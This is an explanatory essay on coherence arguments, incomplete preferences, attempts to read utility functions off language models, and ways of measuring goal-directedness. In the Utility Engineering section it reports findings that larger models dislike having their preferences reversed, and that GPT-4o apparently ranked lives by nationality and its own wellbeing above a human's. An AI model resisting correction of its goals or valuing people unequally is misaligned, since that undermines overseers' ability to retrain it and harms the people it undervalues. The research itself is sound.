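He does not claim that consistent choices reveal a single utility function. In another of his examples, a hospital administrator approves every project that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every project that costs more than $600,000. If no project falls in between, the administrator's choices fit a value of $510,000 per life as well as they fit $590,000.

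### Whether any theorem proves it

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to a claim that often accompanies these examples, that "coherence theorems" prove an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examined the theorems that writers cite and found none that proves this.

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey all connect conditions on preferences with a utility function, but none of them is about dominated strategies. Arguments about bets that guarantee a loss, like the one with the apple, restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky offers as the real argument, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

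Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. Omohundro left out the completeness condition. Without it, an agent can avoid circular preferences and still have no utility function.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered in the comments with a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on every move from one situation to another and never loses money overall on a round trip. If the agent would pay to move from A to B and pay again to move from B to C, then it must demand payment to move from C back to A. Shah's two-line proof is that otherwise the three moves would be a money pump.

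Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but replied that it only rules out circular preferences and does not establish expected utility maximisation. Shah pointed out that it also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. The two ended up agreeing about what the mathematics shows, but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or had merely left an assumption unstated, as people often do when they put a theorem into English.

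Shah thinks coherence theorems alone cannot show that advanced AI will be dangerous. That conclusion also requires an argument that the AI will have goals, and he thinks there are plausible arguments for this.

### An agent that remembers what it turned down

An agent that must choose between two things will choose one of them, but Thornley argues that its preferences may still be incomplete. He distinguishes two ways an agent can lack a preference. If it is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot will make it prefer that pot. If it has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, it may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. He calls the second case a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap has incomplete preferences.

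Gaps in an agent's preferences can also expose it to a money pump. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it might swap them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it might then swap the album for the egg. It would then have the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both.

Unlike the diner, this agent never has to make the trades, because its preferences also allow it to refuse them. It can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than something it has already turned down. So after giving up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album.

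Thornley argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which trades are coming, can look ahead and has transitive strict preferences. The rule could do so only if everything it still allowed were worse than something it forbade. But anything forbidden is worse than an option the agent gave up earlier, so by transitivity everything on offer would be worse than that earlier option. An agent that looked ahead would have foreseen this and kept the earlier option.

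The agent's choice between the album and the egg depends on what it turned down before, so an observer who saw only the second offer might conclude that the agent prefers the album. To find the gap, the observer would have to repeat the offer without the earlier choice and add small sums to each side.

Defenders of the original argument reply that avoiding money pumps is too low a standard. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes a weak kind of efficiency, in which nobody can pump the system for money, from a strong kind, in which the system also takes every certain gain. The character who criticises Wentworth's claims expects sufficiently competent systems to have the strong kind.

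The difference is easiest to see in a machine with two parts, one that wants clips and one that wants staples, where either part can veto a trade. The machine is offered 10 clips for 1 of its staples, then 10 staples for 1 of its clips. Each trade would leave one part worse off, and that part vetoes it, so the machine refuses both. Accepting both would have gained it 9 clips and 9 staples.

The researcher Wentworth used such divided agents to argue that capable systems need not have utility functions, but he later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that the parts of such an agent will make contracts with each other, so agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit or modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences.

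Thornley answered that this argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which he calls a "myopic veto rule". His own rule would do better in the example if the machine knew about both offers. By refusing the first trade, the machine would have given up the chance to gain 9 clips and 9 staples. The rule would then not let it refuse the second trade as well and gain nothing, so it would accept, losing a clip and gaining 10 staples. No other available result would have given it both more clips and more staples.

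A machine that does not know which offers will come is a harder case. To take every overall gain, it would need something like a fixed exchange rate between clips and staples, and an agent that always trades at a fixed rate is hard to tell apart from one with complete preferences. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much an agent knows about its future choices, and on whether it would give up leaving two things unranked in return for larger gains.

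### Whether capable agents would avoid exploitation

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) instead asks whether a capable AI would bother to make itself immune to guaranteed losses. He divides the argument into three premises: that an agent which violates any of the four conditions is open to a guaranteed loss, that advanced AI will avoid such losses, and that knowing this would help people predict what the AI will do. He rejects the full-strength version of each.

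Continuity is the clearest exception to the first premise. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. Each penny buys a lower chance of disaster, so the agent isn't guaranteed to lose, though its choices may be odd. Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness. He suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to model how an AI behaves, but he doesn't argue this in detail.

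Against the second premise, he points out that successful organisations can have circular preferences. Suppose a company's board has three members and decides by majority vote:

- Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y.
- Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z.
- Carol and Alice prefer Z to X.

A board that decides by vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if each member's preferences are consistent. Many companies still decide by vote despite strong competition, so the danger from such cycles must be small or the benefits of voting must outweigh it.

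The danger may be small because a money pump needs somebody who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Such a person could often use fraud or force instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Staying consistent also takes a great deal of computing, because the agent has to check every choice against every other. It could otherwise use that computing to learn how the stock market works, for instance.

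An AI that designs its own successor has a further reason to hesitate. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any consistent successor must lack one of those preferences. The successor might then pay to swap C for A, which the first AI would regard as paying to make things worse.

The third premise fails if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, because even the diner's three trades fit a utility function that treats a mushroom slice at the start and one at the end as different outcomes. Bales concludes that to make a useful argument, we must first specify which utility functions an AI is likely to have.

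A weaker claim survives, which is that pressure to be competent will push AI systems towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, mainly in situations they often meet and in those where exploitation is a real risk. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already defended the argument in similar terms, as evidence of a force towards such behaviour rather than a proof of it. On this view, an observer should expect a capable machine to pass tests that resemble its ordinary work, but has less reason to expect consistency elsewhere.

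### Designing agents with gaps, or without them

More recent work treats consistency as partly a choice for developers. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes that developers deliberately train agents to have some gaps in their preferences. Such an agent would have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. A factory machine of this kind would prefer 1,000 clips over ten days to 900 over ten days, but would have no preference between either and 500 clips over five days.

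Thornley proves that an agent with such preferences, if it also meets some other conditions, maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. He argues that it would therefore do useful work without resisting shutdown. If every offer lasted ten days, the agent would look like an ordinary maximiser. An observer would find the gap in its preferences only by having it choose between courses of different lengths.

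In 2026 the discussion also covered independence. A person with Allais's preferences can avoid the two-penny loss by making a plan before the coin toss and keeping to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. The person pays the first penny, moves the switch to the $5 million and leaves it there. But after a favourable toss the person would rather have the certain million, so keeping to the plan means acting against a present preference, which Thornley's rule does not require.

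Andrews proposes the opposite of Thornley's gaps. Developers could give AI systems artificial shopping problems, measure how far the answers depart from the generalised axiom and penalise the departure in training. Nobody would need to supply correct answers, because the axiom compares the system's choices only with one another. Andrews stresses that the penalty would not determine what the system wants. It would remove the contradiction between the first shopper's Monday and Tuesday choices, but it would be zero both for a shopper who maximises *xy* and for one who maximises the smaller of *x* + 2*y* and 2*x* + *y*.

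## Language models asked to choose between outcomes

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. It can answer hundreds of thousands of questions about what it prefers, whereas a shopper makes only a few purchases a week. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and his colleagues used such answers to fit a utility function to each of 23 language models. Their study is the most direct attempt so far to read utility functions off AI systems. For the more capable models, the fitted function predicted most of the answers, but researchers disagree about what else it can predict.

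### From answers to utilities

The team wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some concern the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others concern the world, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking the Earth. The team then followed these steps with each language model:

1. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. The model must reply with one letter.
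2. Ask ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times in the other. The replies can vary because the software picks each word partly at random.
3. Find the utilities that best match how often the model picked each outcome.
4. Look for new pairs whose utilities seem close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, ask about those, and fit the utilities again.
5. Test the utilities on pairs that played no part in the fitting.

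500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. By default, the method uses roughly 9,000 of these pairs and collects about 180,000 answers per model.

The third step uses a formula named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next, with an average *μ* and a spread *σ*, and that the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The chance of picking *x* over *y* is then

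*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*(*x*)² + *σ*(*y*)²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the square root equals 1, each choice frequency corresponds to a difference in average utility:

| How often the model picks *x* over *y* | *μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.52 |
| 85% | 1.04 |
| 95% | 1.64 |

Suppose a model picks a kayak over a pet parrot in nine answers out of ten when the kayak is listed first and in five out of ten when it is listed second. That is 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent, so the formula puts the kayak's utility 0.52 above the parrot's. If the model picks the parrot over a coffee mug 85 per cent of the time, the parrot is 1.04 above the mug and the kayak is 1.56 above it. The formula then predicts that the model will pick the kayak over the mug about 94 per cent of the time, which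 the researchers can check by asking it. Their accuracy score only requires the model to pick the kayak more than half the time, so 60 per cent would also count as a success.

This method estimates the gaps between utilities from how often a model changes its answer to the same question. If a model always gave the same answer to each question, its answers would reveal the order of the outcomes but not the size of the gaps, because any large enough gap would produce the same choice every time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the gaps through choices between gambles. The two methods can give different results, so the team also tested the models on gambles.

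### How well the utilities fit

The team measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Models with higher scores tended to give answers that fit a utility function better, with a correlation of 0.76. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random.

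Circular preferences, like those of the diner with three kinds of pizza, also became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, compared with the quarter expected if each choice were made by coin toss.

To test how models value gambles, the team treated each gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, as a single outcome, fitted a utility to it and compared that utility with the gamble's expected utility. The average error shrank as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.87. Error also fell with capability when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, though the correlation was weaker, at −0.68. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. More capable models thus came closer to valuing gambles at their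 expected utility, but the results do not show that any model does so exactly.

Choices about delayed money make it difficult to attribute a single lasting utility function to a model. Researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. An agent that discounts in this way may prefer $1,000 today to $1,200 in a month, yet prefer $1,200 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. If it still discounts from the present a year later, it will switch to the $1,000.

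Bostrom argued that a paperclip maximiser would resist a change of goal. The team tested whether language models show a similar aversion by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asking the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. The team notes that this does not show that present models actively resist such changes.

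The good fit is a real finding, because the answers could have been too inconsistent for a utility function to fit them well. About 1,000 numbers, an average and a spread for each outcome, can summarise the answers to 124,750 questions. But a system that only predicted what a typical writer in its training text would say could also answer consistently. *Utility Engineering* found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another, and suggests that this is because the models learned from overlapping text. The team still thinks "bias" is too weak a word for preferences with so much structure.

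For three of Meta's Llama models, the researchers also trained a simple formula to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it read the description. In the smallest model, the predictions were little better than chance at identifying which outcome the model would pick, but in the largest they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. The largest model's internal activity therefore contains information about how it will rank outcomes. To show that the model uses this information to choose, researchers would need to change that activity and see whether its choices change too.

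### How many lives for one life

The most widely discussed results concern human lives. The team asked models to choose between outcomes in which different numbers of people from different countries were saved from terminal illness. For each country, they fitted a curve of the form *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of people saved, and then calculated how many people from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. By the same method, it would trade about ten Christians for one atheist, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

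These ratios are very sensitive to the shape of the curves. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. Suppose a model picks the Japanese group 68 per cent of the time when the groups are the same size. With the same spread as before, *b* is about 0.46 higher for Japan. The exchange rate is then about 2.5 to one if *a* is 0.5 and about ten to one if *a* is 0.2.

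The lower value of *a* means that the model's choices depend less on the number of people saved. With *a* at 0.2, it would pick 200 people over 100 from the same country only about 55 per cent of the time. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from a mild preference for one country combined with this weak response to numbers, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model would give up ten people for one if it had to choose.

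The wording of the question also matters, because it presents the options as observations and asks which implied state of the world the model prefers. News that lifeboats rescued 100 people is good for those people, but it also implies that a ship sank. Similarly, a report of people saved from illness implies something about health in their country, and a model might respond partly to that. Its answer would then reflect its beliefs as well as the value it places on a life.

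### Order, wording and the option of indifference

When models must answer A or B and the comparison is close, they often favour one letter. When Mazeika's team offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it chose whichever came first. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both. The team argues that always picking A is how GPT-4o expresses indifference when it must give a letter. Averaging the two orders counts this as a 50–50 choice, and across many models this made the utilities much better at predicting answers to new pairs.

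The example does not distinguish indifference from the preferential gaps that Thornley described. If GPT-4o still picked A at both $2,500 and $4,000, its preferences would have a gap. Thurstone's formula cannot represent gaps and treats them as ties.

For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across question formats. The team translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, replaced the option letters with numbers or colours, and placed the questions after long extracts from software projects.

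Telling a model to answer as a particular person had a much larger effect. Its utilities when answering as the politician Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A fitted utility function therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and adding a single sentence to them can change it.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the models' replies by more than the typical difference between countries in the human responses. They also rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express contrasting cultural values and had models rate them. Asking the models for their reasons before the rating significantly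 changed the results for three of the six pairs of values.

These findings are compatible with the strong correlations in *Utility Engineering*. A correlation over 500 outcomes can stay high even if outcomes of similar value change places, because outcomes of very different value, such as an asteroid strike and a kayak, always keep their order. Comparisons between lives in different countries are among the close comparisons, so they may depend more on the format.

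Khan and colleagues tested those comparisons by asking GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries in the original study, using two scales. The four-point scale forced it to lean towards one country in each pair, and its answers produced a ranking, as in the original study. The five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose that option in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score.

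This result undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a deeply ingrained ranking of lives by nationality, but the forced answers still carry some information. If the model had only favoured a position on the page, asking in both orders would have cancelled the effect and left the countries level. Some weak tendency separated them, and the middle option let the model avoid acting on it. Such a tendency could matter when a system must decide which of two relief shipments leaves first and may have no neutral option, but it matters less when the system can decline to choose or send both.

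### Whether the answers predict actions

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they endorse with the choices they make in detailed scenarios. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), that comparison found substantial differences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a wider move in research towards detailed scenarios, because what models say often differs from what they do.

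The forced choices in *Utility Engineering* are mainly stated preferences, since the model's answer doesn't bring about the outcome it picks. To get closer to ordinary behaviour, Mazeika's team asked open but still hypothetical questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a Boston museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the ten paintings would do so only 10 per cent of the time, so the utilities carry over to a different kind of question.

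Training a model to make different forced choices does not necessarily bring its answers to open questions closer to those choices. Researchers trained a small Llama model to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. Its agreement with the assembly on new pairs of outcomes rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, but the share of open questions in which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent.

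Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They first repeated the fitting method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They fitted separate utilities for four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the answers to new pairs, so the method also fitted the newer models well.

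Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model wrote one version for an outcome it ranked high and another for an outcome it ranked low. Three AI judges compared the two versions without seeing the outcomes attached to them. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could produce better or worse work and that the judges would notice the difference.

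| One version of the prompt | The other version | How often the first version produced the better work, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| A prize the model ranked high | A prize the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to perform well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

Offering the models prizes they preferred made no detectable difference to their work. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect ran from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, and larger gaps in utility did not help. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not change the result.

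Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal or a person, and that apparently bad preferences are therefore not necessarily dangerous. They did not test the most capable models available. Their result could also have another explanation, because effort depends on beliefs as well as utilities. A model that treats the sponsor as fictional, or thinks extra effort will not affect who wins, has no reason to work harder even if it values the prize.

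The results for harmful prizes are some evidence against that explanation, since the models did worse work for a sponsor who was just as fictional. But developers train models not to help with harmful projects, and a model could have learned to respond to harmful-sounding words without weighing the outcome.

Whether preferences carry over may also depend on the task. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, also from 2026, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Choosing a charity to recommend is more like the original questions than writing a better essay is.

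*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly models how preferences lead to actions in games. It separates the utility of outcomes from the value of actions, which depends on what the partner may do and on the rounds still to come. As with the factory machines, players with the same preferences can choose differently if their beliefs differ. To infer preferences from such a game, a researcher has to make an assumption about how the player expects the partner to behave. If that assumption is wrong, caution could look like a dislike of cooperation.

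Researchers can also infer a model's preferences from its actions instead of asking it about outcomes. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gives models decisions with uncertain results and infers how they weigh different kinds of error. For example, if a model blocks a payment whenever it puts the chance of fraud above 20 per cent, it treats a missed fraud as four times as bad as a false alarm. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. However, they are trade-offs within a particular task, and a four-to-one ratio for payments would not predict how the same model ranks receiving a kayak against a fall in global poverty.

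## A robot that shoots blue objects

A goal attributed to a machine can fit everything it does in familiar surroundings but fail to predict what it does in new ones. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) describes a machine that appears to have an obvious goal but, he argues, has none.

### A rule that looks like a goal

Alexander's robot has a camera and a laser. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera around and works out the average colour of the pixels. If there is enough blue, the robot stops, fires at the part of the scene that looks blue and then continues. An onlooker would soon conclude that the robot is trying to rid the world of blue objects, and might guess at a purpose, such as killing cancer cells that a surgeon has marked with blue dye.

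Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. Destroying the projector would reduce the amount of blue, but the robot ignores it and fires through the hologram. It does the same every time it enters the room. He also imagines fitting the robot with a lens that makes blue look yellow and yellow look blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this, and afterwards it shoots yellow objects.

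Failure alone does not show that the robot has no goal, because a good hologram could fool a machine that really wanted less blue. Alexander therefore adds a side module with human-level intelligence, which can watch what the robot does but cannot read its program. Even after the module learns exactly how hologram projectors work, the robot still fires at the hologram, because its program never consults the module. The module has the same evidence as any onlooker, and may likewise conclude that it wants less blue. Once the lens is on, it would wonder why it had stopped shooting blue things.

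One could try to save the theory by giving the robot a more complicated goal, such as reducing whatever its camera currently registers as blue, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adding terms until the curve passes through every known point, even though it then predicts the next one badly. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If the US Department of Homeland Security built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, the robot has no goal of its own, only code that somebody wrote to serve the department's goal.

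### Maximisers that make the same mistakes

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that a simple maximiser could behave in exactly the same way. His version represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells. It always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and its utility function gives negative utility to blue cells. This robot does choose its shots by their expected results, but it would fire at the hologram for ever, because its world model contains no projectors and it never learns from a failed shot.

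The hologram therefore distinguishes Alexander's robot only from maximisers with a better world model. An engineer would have to look inside the robots to distinguish Alexander's from Dai's. Alexander's robot contains no prediction about its shots, but Dai's does, and if the engineer changed that prediction so that the robot expected its shots to fail, the robot would no longer have a reason to fire.

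The robot's utility function is exact, but it is defined over a grid of coloured cells, and the world is not such a grid. Dai therefore asked what the robot "actually wants", and the people who answered him disagreed. One thought it wants to see less blue in its grid, so altering the camera would serve it as well as shooting. Another thought it wants fewer blue cells in the world as its current model represents it, and that this probably matches no coherent utility function over the real world.

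*The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* (2021) considers a robot that learned its behaviour from rewards for blasting blue objects. Its designers would have been trying to build a maximiser, though they would not have designed it very well. If the robot trained on cancer cells dyed blue, the rewards would fit the goal of destroying blue things and, nearly as well, the goal of destroying cancer cells. The robot would act differently under the two goals when dye floats free, when a healthy cell has absorbed some, or when a cancerous cell has not.

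The post describes a hypothetical robot that notices this. It would treat its reward as a noisy guide to some other goal, act cautiously while several goals remained plausible, and ask its programmers which one they meant. As it grew more capable, it would also have to allow for biases in their answers and for its own ability to influence them. A robot trained with rewards would not do this naturally, so engineers would have to design it in. Without that design, a complete record of the robot's training would not show which of the two goals it would follow in a patient whose tumour has not taken up the dye.

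### A utility function for every policy

Alexander's claim that the robot maximises nothing seems to conflict with a simple mathematical result, which is that any policy at all maximises some utility function. Let *h* be the history so far, meaning everything the agent has observed and done, and let *π*(*h*) be the action that policy *π* prescribes next. Then give each action *a* the utility

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = *π*(*h*), and 0 otherwise.

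An agent that follows *π* collects 1 at every step, which is the most it can get, and it collects 1 less for each departure from *π*.

Suppose the robot meets a blue box, a grey wall and a blue hologram. It shoots the box, ignores the wall and shoots the hologram. The function gives 1 to each of these actions, so the robot scores 3, and any other sequence of actions scores 2 or less. A robot with the opposite wiring would ignore the box, shoot the wall and ignore the hologram. Its function would also be the opposite, so it would score 3 as well.

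Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, used a version of this construction in his work on "O-maximisers". These agents assign a utility to each whole history of actions and observations, whereas a reward maximiser adds up the rewards it receives. Dewey wanted to show that all O-maximisers share a characteristic pattern of behaviour, as he had done for reward maximisers, but he could not, because any agent can be written as an O-maximiser. His utility function gives 1 to a history in which every action matches the agent's policy and 0 to every other history.

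Even these trivial functions are not unique. If a fault makes the robot miss a box, Dewey's function gives the whole history 0 whatever the robot does next, while the step-by-step function still gives the prescribed action the highest value at each later step. As long as the robot never departs from its policy, its behaviour fits both functions equally well.

Shah's argument about coherence theorems uses the same construction. One of his examples is a robot that only twitches. It maximises a function that rewards twitching, and nobody can exploit it, yet few people would say it is pursuing a goal. Shah also imagines an agent that can predict the results of its actions very accurately but does not use those predictions to choose what to do, much like the robot with the side module. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises: all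 behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts the argument as technically sound but objects that Shah overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals.

Yudkowsky has since answered that training would remove strange preferences of this kind. If developers grade an agent on later outcomes, an agent that values running in circles will get poor grades. This is a good reason to expect goals in systems trained that way, but it depends on how people train AI and doesn't follow from the mere existence of a utility function.

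The trivial function predicts nothing new because nobody can write it down without already knowing the policy. Suppose the camera can show 1,000 different scenes, and in each the robot either fires or moves on. The policy and the function then each have 1,000 entries, one per scene. An observer who has watched the robot in 900 of the scenes can fill in 900 entries. In each of the other 100, a function that gives firing the higher utility fits the observations as well as one that gives moving on the higher utility, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions. An observer who assumes that the robot wants less blue can make a prediction for all 1,000 scenes, but the prediction will fail in a scene that contains a projector, and the observer will learn that the assumption is wrong.

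A machine built around the trivial function would be just as uninformative. It would have to run the original policy to find out which action has a utility of 1. It would then label that action with a 1 and perform it. An engineer could remove the labelling without changing the machine's behaviour.

### When a utility function is informative

The trivial function works because it assigns utility to the actions themselves. *A simple toy coherence theorem* avoids this by letting utility depend only on the final state. If earlier steps could carry any reward, any policy could be made optimal by rewarding each action it prescribes enough to outweigh everything that came later.

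The lens shows how this restriction limits the utility functions that fit the robot's behaviour. Suppose the robot faces a blue box and a yellow box and has power for one shot. Without the lens it shoots the blue box, and with the lens it shoots the yellow one. If utility depends only on which box is left, the first choice requires leaving the yellow box to have at least as much utility as leaving the blue one, and the second requires the reverse. Only functions that give both outcomes the same utility fit both choices, and those functions do not predict which box the robot will shoot.

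The contradiction disappears if the description of the outcome includes the lens, because "yellow box left, lens off" and "blue box left, lens on" can then both have high utility. As with Thoma's coffee and tea, the test is informative only if the observer fixes the description beforehand.

Another way to test for a goal is to change what an action does while keeping the scene the same, give the agent a chance to learn of the change, and see whether it acts differently. The first reply to Alexander's post points out that the robot's decisions do not depend on their effects. It fires in the same way whether the shot destroys a box, passes through a hologram or never leaves a broken laser. A machine that wanted less blue and could learn would stop shooting at the hologram and look for what produces it.

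Dai's robot fails this test even though it is a maximiser, because its world model cannot learn. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence that a system has a goal than failing is evidence that it lacks one. Even a pass is not conclusive, since a programmer who foresaw the changes could have written a rule for each.

### The intentional stance

We take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance when we treat a system as having beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do what serves those goals. In his view, this is justified when it helps us predict the system's behaviour. In a room full of ordinary objects, an onlooker who knows nothing about the robot's program can predict its shots by supposing that it wants less blue. But in the room with the projector, someone who knows the program will predict the shots better than that onlooker.

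MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Under their definition, a decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that it optimises that function. Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. The calculation has four steps:

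1. Choose a candidate utility function, such as 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of expected utility that the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is the measure of randomness. These policies range from always going the right way to always going the wrong way, so the mouse doesn't have to be perfect to count as goal-directed.
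3. Pick the policy from this set that best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability which that policy gave to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the same figure for a guesser who gives every move an equal chance.

With a single decision among *n* actions, the result is

MEG = the highest average of [ln *p*(action) − ln(1/*n*)],

where *p* is the probability under one of the policies from the second step. Those policies choose each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *β* × (expected utility of the action). The number *β* stands for the mouse's skill. At 0 the mouse moves at random, and as *β* grows it takes the better action more and more reliably.

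Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a *β* of about 1.1. Its average log probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. For a coin flip, the average is ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The difference is about 0.368 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If the mouse always went towards the cheese, the difference would reach its maximum of about 0.693 nats.

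| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

The mouse in the last row scores as highly as the one that goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, because avoiding cheese so consistently is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and his co-authors note that one could give such scores a minus sign. They also interpret the score as an amount of evidence. Ten separate decisions at 0.37 nats each add up to 3.7 nats, which typically favours the cheese-seeking policy over coin-flipping by about 40 to 1.

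Multiplying all the utilities by 2 leaves the score unchanged, because a *β* half as large then gives the same prediction.

### What the measure finds in the robot

The blue robot can be scored in the same way. Suppose it can shoot either a blue box or a grey box in an ordinary room, and either the projector or the hologram in a hologram room. Destroying the blue box or the projector removes one blue thing from the world, and the other shots remove none. The robot always fires at whatever looks blue, so it makes the better choice in every ordinary room and the worse one in every hologram room.

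| Share of rooms with a hologram | MEG for "less blue" in nats |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 |
| All | 0.69 |

The program is the same in every row. In the last row the robot gets the top score because it shoots as a machine that wanted to protect blue things would. MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on circumstances as a limitation of their method. Two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. They suggest that later work might separate true goals from spurious ones by changing the conditions and checking which utility function still predicts the behaviour.

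The method avoids the trivial utility function by restricting what utility can depend on. If it depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three possible functions: one that rewards getting it, one that rewards missing it and one that treats both outcomes the same. If utility could depend on the moves themselves, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, so the team sees little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

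Another option is to penalise complicated utility functions. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and his colleagues assigned higher starting probabilities to simpler utility functions, then used a system's behaviour to estimate how likely it was to be an agent with a goal rather than "just a device". Under this approach, "less blue" is more probable than "less of whatever the camera registers as blue, except for holograms" until there is strong enough evidence for the exception.

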